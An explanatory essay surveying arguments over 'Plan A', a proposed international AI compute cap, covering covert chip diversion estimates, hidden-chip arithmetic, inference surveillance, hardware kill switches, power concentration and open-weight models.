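Plan A accepts that some cheating could go undetected. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes Plan A's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. Plan A estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

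The estimate depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The team's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds further down, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would take about 14 years to make a year's progress, or about 6 to 22 years across that range. The team remains very uncertain, and its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

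The plan also heavily restricts progress in algorithms, because new methods spread to hidden projects and chips don't. Legal developers would advance mainly by adding chips. The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

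The authors worry more that the deal will collapse. They put the chance that it dissolves or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50%, five times the chance they give a covert project of succeeding. Alexander cites the record of arms control, in which the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.

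If Plan A collapsed, it could leave the world worse off than before. Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, notes that the plan lets countries build up huge numbers of chips while restricting how they use them. If the deal failed, they could turn all those chips to AI research at once. The threat to destroy each other's data centres is meant to prevent this, but it works only if each side can detect a violation quickly and reliably. Limiting the number of chips would leave fewer to misuse. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A built around limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own.

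### How many hidden chips would defeat a cap

If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The same run would take 1,000 chips about eight years, long enough for inspectors to find the chips or for the project to become obsolete.

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Better training methods would shorten that time, so the last two columns show it after two years of improvement, at 2.5-fold and sixfold a year.

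| Hidden chips | Today's methods | 6.25 times as efficient | 36 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.3 years | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 46 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | Under a day |

The last two columns assume that the project learns the new methods and that they work as well in smaller runs.

A thousand chips is not many. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660 times as large, and the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case alone would hold about 1,040 chips if each had the usual eight. Each of those 1,040 would be faster than an H100. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, but a government could gather some of them.

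A cap meant to keep everyone from having a 10^26-class model would fail if even a very small share of chips were hidden. About 8,000 hidden chips could train such a model in a year with today's methods. That is 0.05% of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, and half the lowest share that Plan A estimates China could divert. After two years of better methods, between 220 and 1,300 chips would be enough. No one who has proposed an inspection system claims it would be that thorough.

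A leak of around 1% does much less harm if the danger lies far above today's models. If a dangerous system took 10^29 FLOP to train, all 660,000 smuggled chips working together would need 12 years with today's methods, but only about four months if methods became 36 times as efficient. A cap that leaked this much could still delay such a system by years, provided that algorithms improved slowly and the governments kept to the deal. If a government could secretly gather a tenth or more of the leading developers' compute, the AI Futures Project's own estimate implies that it would be only about six times slower than those developers, and the cap would mostly restrain those who obeyed it.

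## Why they say enforcement would cost too much freedom and innovation

To catch even a small share of hidden chips, governments would have to inspect data centres closely for as long as the cap lasted. Many opponents think governments would misuse that power. They also think that even if nobody evaded the cap, it would do more harm than the AI it restrained.

### Surveillance

Critics of Plan A often warn of a surveillance state without explaining whom the government would watch. The reviewer in *AI 2040* expects it to watch nearly everyone who uses AI. Plan A would give governments physical access to most inference, the running of trained models to answer requests. Optical taps in data centres would let inspectors read the traffic as plain text. The taps are meant to check that nobody breaks the deal, but because Plan A expects most of the economy to run on AI, they could also expose a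 company's plans, an engineer's designs or a candidate's campaign strategy. Nobody could avoid them by running an advanced new model at home, because the plan would ban new open-weight models.

Plan A does promise some privacy. Certain models would run with "zero data retention", meaning the AI company keeps no record of what users ask. But the plan allows this only for weaker models, on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion with no such protection. If the world reached all three limits, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the computing power and the partial one about a thousandth. The partial tier would still be about six times the world's whole stock of AI computing power in late 2025, which might be enough for everyday chatbots, but most computing in the economy described in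 Plan A would run without either guarantee.

The reviewer also thinks a government could easily drop the guarantee and keep the taps. Plan A contains elaborate threats to stop countries from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy. One commenter argued more generally that any plan to spread power can be changed slightly so that the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they will prefer the changed version. That argument would also apply to police forces and tax offices, which courts and elections do sometimes restrain. But those restraints took a long time to build, and Plan A would need similar ones within a few years.

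Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam as saying that the proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the proposals are meant to prevent authoritarianism, and he favours third-party audits of AI companies. Mowshowitz replies that income-tax reporting, the war on drugs and the response to Covid intruded further on the same freedoms in countries that stayed free. That is a fair answer to comparisons with twentieth-century dictatorships, but it doesn't justify another intrusion, and Mowshowitz would like to undo many of the existing ones.

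Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that governments already regulate other products this way. American factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that buy from them, register with the government and submit to inspection. Patients put up with paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would call the system a panopticon. Alexander expects similar rules to move the chip industry from about average to around the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He adds that the chip-sale rules of January 2026, which hardly anyone protested, already require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory test their chips' performance and to certify that customers won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the government.

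Both comparisons are about who makes, buys and houses chips. They are a reply to people who think registering chips would itself create a dystopia, but not to the reviewer, who is concerned about the monitoring of what people type into the models. A closer medical comparison would be a government that could listen to every conversation between doctor and patient.

Alexander points out that companies already monitor inference. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the killer's ChatGPT conversations to the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. Alexander argues that Plan A's guarantee of zero data retention would end such monitoring, but because the guarantee is limited, it would do so for only some users. A company reading its customers' messages is also different from a government having its own equipment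 in the building.

One of Plan A's writers addressed inference in a reply to the review, asking whether surveillance would be any less bad without the plan. The writer argued that in most of the alternatives, fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would see less of how they used it, but accepted that a complete shutdown of AI development might be less threatening to privacy. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, so the taps would mainly let the public and foreign governments see what it sees. A commenter on the review disagreed, arguing that today the government can demand recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but has to go through the company. With hardware access, the commenter said, it would not need the company's help.

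The author also gave a more useful answer, which was that Plan A would still work without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. If so, the authors could remove much of the surveillance from the plan, though a government could still put it back.

A cap on training alone requires less monitoring. An inspector enforcing MIRI's limit must know how much training a cluster does but doesn't need to know what its users ask. Plan A proposes watching inference more closely, partly to create records of AI used for dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart, though, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time answering practice tasks, which can look like ordinary inference from outside.

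### Switches inside the chips

NVIDIA objects to controls built into the hardware. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). That August, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack in processors that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI.

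CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that Reber used the Clipper Chip as a warning. The American government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, and it had a built-in way for officials to unlock messages. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* connects Reber's post to an American lawmaker's proposal that AI chips verify their location, and reports that NVIDIA prefers software features that the owner controls.

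NVIDIA has a commercial reason to take this position, because Chinese customers are unlikely to want chips that Washington can turn off. But the security problem is real, and it is worse for Plan A than for most proposals, because Plan A would let either of two rival governments halt the chips. A hacker who gained control of the switch could stop much of the economy. The examples of scanners and radar are less relevant, because Plan A's rules cover specialised AI chips in data centres. A location check is also less dangerous than a kill switch, because it doesn't let anyone stop a chip. A government could enforce MIRI's cap through inspections, without location checks or kill switches.

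### Who would hold the power

Howard (2023) wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in response to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and attacked its proposal for licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested that developers might need a government licence to release the most capable models widely, and perhaps to develop them. It compared this to licences in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. It considered licences for development because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

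Howard's argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it.
2. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study it and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.
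4. Anyone who wants power will then try to get the full model. States and large companies can train their own, which Howard put at about $100 million in 2023, and criminals can steal one.

The strongest AI would end up with states, large firms and thieves, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted version. Howard expected the licensing board to become perhaps the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for the companies it regulated. He would regulate risky uses instead, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

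Howard wrote only briefly about compute limits in his essay. He thought nobody could enforce them without surveillance of all computers, because gamers could pool their machines to train a model. Home computers have so far contributed much less than he expected, which weakens his argument.

His argument about power also applies to a cap, but differently. A licence lets approved companies train models that nobody else may train, while a cap holds everyone to the same limit. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 hours on a single H100, or roughly $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, which thousands of organisations could afford. But companies that trained larger models before the cap would still have them, and no newcomer could legally catch up, so a low cap could protect today's leaders.

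A lead author of the licensing paper has since replied that the paper acknowledged each of Howard's main points, but agreed that it should have discussed centralisation more. The author still sees a good case for some licensing. At a 2023 webinar, the lead author and co-authors asked Howard whether he would release an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than the vote. He answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. The lead author objects that this doesn't address what to do if he is wrong. Howard's essay does consider very powerful AI, but it assumes that many defenders with good models can hold off the few people who want to cause harm. That may be true of software, which defenders can patch quickly, but it is less plausible for a new virus.

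Verdon shares Howard's concern. He told Lex Fridman that a government-backed AI cartel is a more likely danger than a takeover by machines. A commenter on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* has the same concern. The commenter warned that such controls give government the machinery to "prohibit minds it dislikes", but allowed that this machinery might still be necessary.

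Supporters of limits answer that an unrestrained race concentrates power too. Alexander expects that, by default, one company will win the race and take over much of the paid work people now do. The company and its government will then either merge or fight for control. Plan A is supposed to prevent this with its common ceiling and published research. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

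Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that giving the state more control is a remedy. He argues that states committed the worst past abuses more often than companies did, and that Plan A's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already commandeer a company's production under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Alexander notes that the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026. But one commenter on the reply pointed out that a president who uses these powers loses political support and can be defeated in court. Another member of the Plan A team conceded in the same discussion that the plan would increase governments' involvement in AI, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects them to handle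 it badly.

Each side compares the best case for its own proposal with the worst case for the other's. Plan A spreads power only if governments follow the parts that limit their own control, and the open alternative does so only if no company pulls far ahead when computing power isn't capped.

### Innovation and open-weight models

The direct cost of registering chips is probably small. Alexander guesses that registration would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year. People would lose more by no longer being able to train or download some models.

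Open-weight models matter most to people who can't train their own. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* supports them because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments often can't send sensitive data to an outside company, and academic research needs them. The reviewer of Plan A adds that they also benefit people who don't use them. As with strong encryption, if enough people use private AI, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to.

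Alexander calls the ban on new open-weight models "a genuine cost to freedom", but thinks such models may disappear anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away a model that costs $10 billion. Governments may also ban open-weight models once they can do serious hacking. The reviewer agrees that open weights will probably not survive, but sees no reason to stop defending them. Among the ban's supporters, one Plan A author wrote that leaving weights open would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, but that this might be acceptable if the world had built good enough defences by then.

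Plan A offers published research instead of weights. The AI Futures Project argues that open-source software is useful mainly because users can check it for hidden purposes, and that training code is easier to check than weights, which are billions of unexplained numbers. Published code is also harder to abuse, because training a new model takes far more compute than stripping the safeguards from a finished one. One commenter on the reply to Krier would rather have the weights, because most current methods for examining a model's inner workings need them. Another expected weights to matter more as reinforcement learning grows, because the training data doesn't show what a model learned that way. A member of the Plan A team acknowledged that the public couldn't directly inspect most of the training data either.

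The exchange looks even worse for a start-up or a university. Published methods would help another large company build a comparable model, but a small group without the chips couldn't do much with them. It could rent a model from more suppliers than today, but it couldn't run one privately. Alexander also doubts that foreign suppliers would protect users from censorship, because foreign companies generally comply when the United States tells them to block American customers.

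Krier objects that companies will stop looking for better methods if they must publish them at once. The AI Futures Project agrees that companies would have less incentive to look, but considers this an advantage because nobody can take back a new algorithm once it is known.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that society should not give up property rights and hand power to new institutions without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions". He asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos safe, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability. He thinks safety has improved alongside capability, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want reliable products. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan scales AI quickly to the level of top human experts and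 pauses only then. His reply answers the question about 2023 for Plan A, but not for MIRI's cap, which would stop training well below the level of today's best models.

Montana has put a version of the property-rights view into law. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, lets the state restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. New Hampshire legislators have proposed a similar protection. These measures could hinder state rules on AI, but they would do little to stop a national cap, because federal statutes and treaties override state law. Even a Montana court might accept that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, and it would then have to decide whether the limit was narrow enough.

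### Agreeing in advance on what would justify a slowdown

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sympathises with both sides. He is a techno-optimist who favours building defensive technologies, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics, but in 2025 he suggested that the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the dispute over Plan A is mainly about how fast AI will advance. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, but he doesn't know which to expect. He considers Plan A naive, but less so than the alternatives.

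This explains Naam's position fairly well, since he says evidence of a fast and uncontrolled advance would change his mind. But it doesn't explain the surveillance objection, which gets stronger as AI becomes more important. The reviewer objects to government access to inference because everything that matters may soon depend on inference, and Howard was most worried about licences in the case where AI becomes enormously powerful. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 could still fear government control of it more than the superintelligence itself.

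Buterin also prefers a pause that would halt computing for everyone to one that would let a few governments or companies cut off their rivals and exempt themselves. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction of data centres is closer to the first kind, and he counts this in its favour.

He proposes that critics and people who fear AI agree now on a list of events, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen within a set time. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25% and attacks with autonomous weapons. Both sides could accept the bargain because each expects to be proved right about whether such events will happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could make the promise binding, because developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

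The choice of events is also a problem, because each of Buterin's examples is itself a disaster. If AI advances as fast as Plan A warns it could, the first one might come too late for a slowdown to help. Earlier signs, such as AI doing most AI research, would leave more time, but critics would be less likely to accept them as proof of danger.
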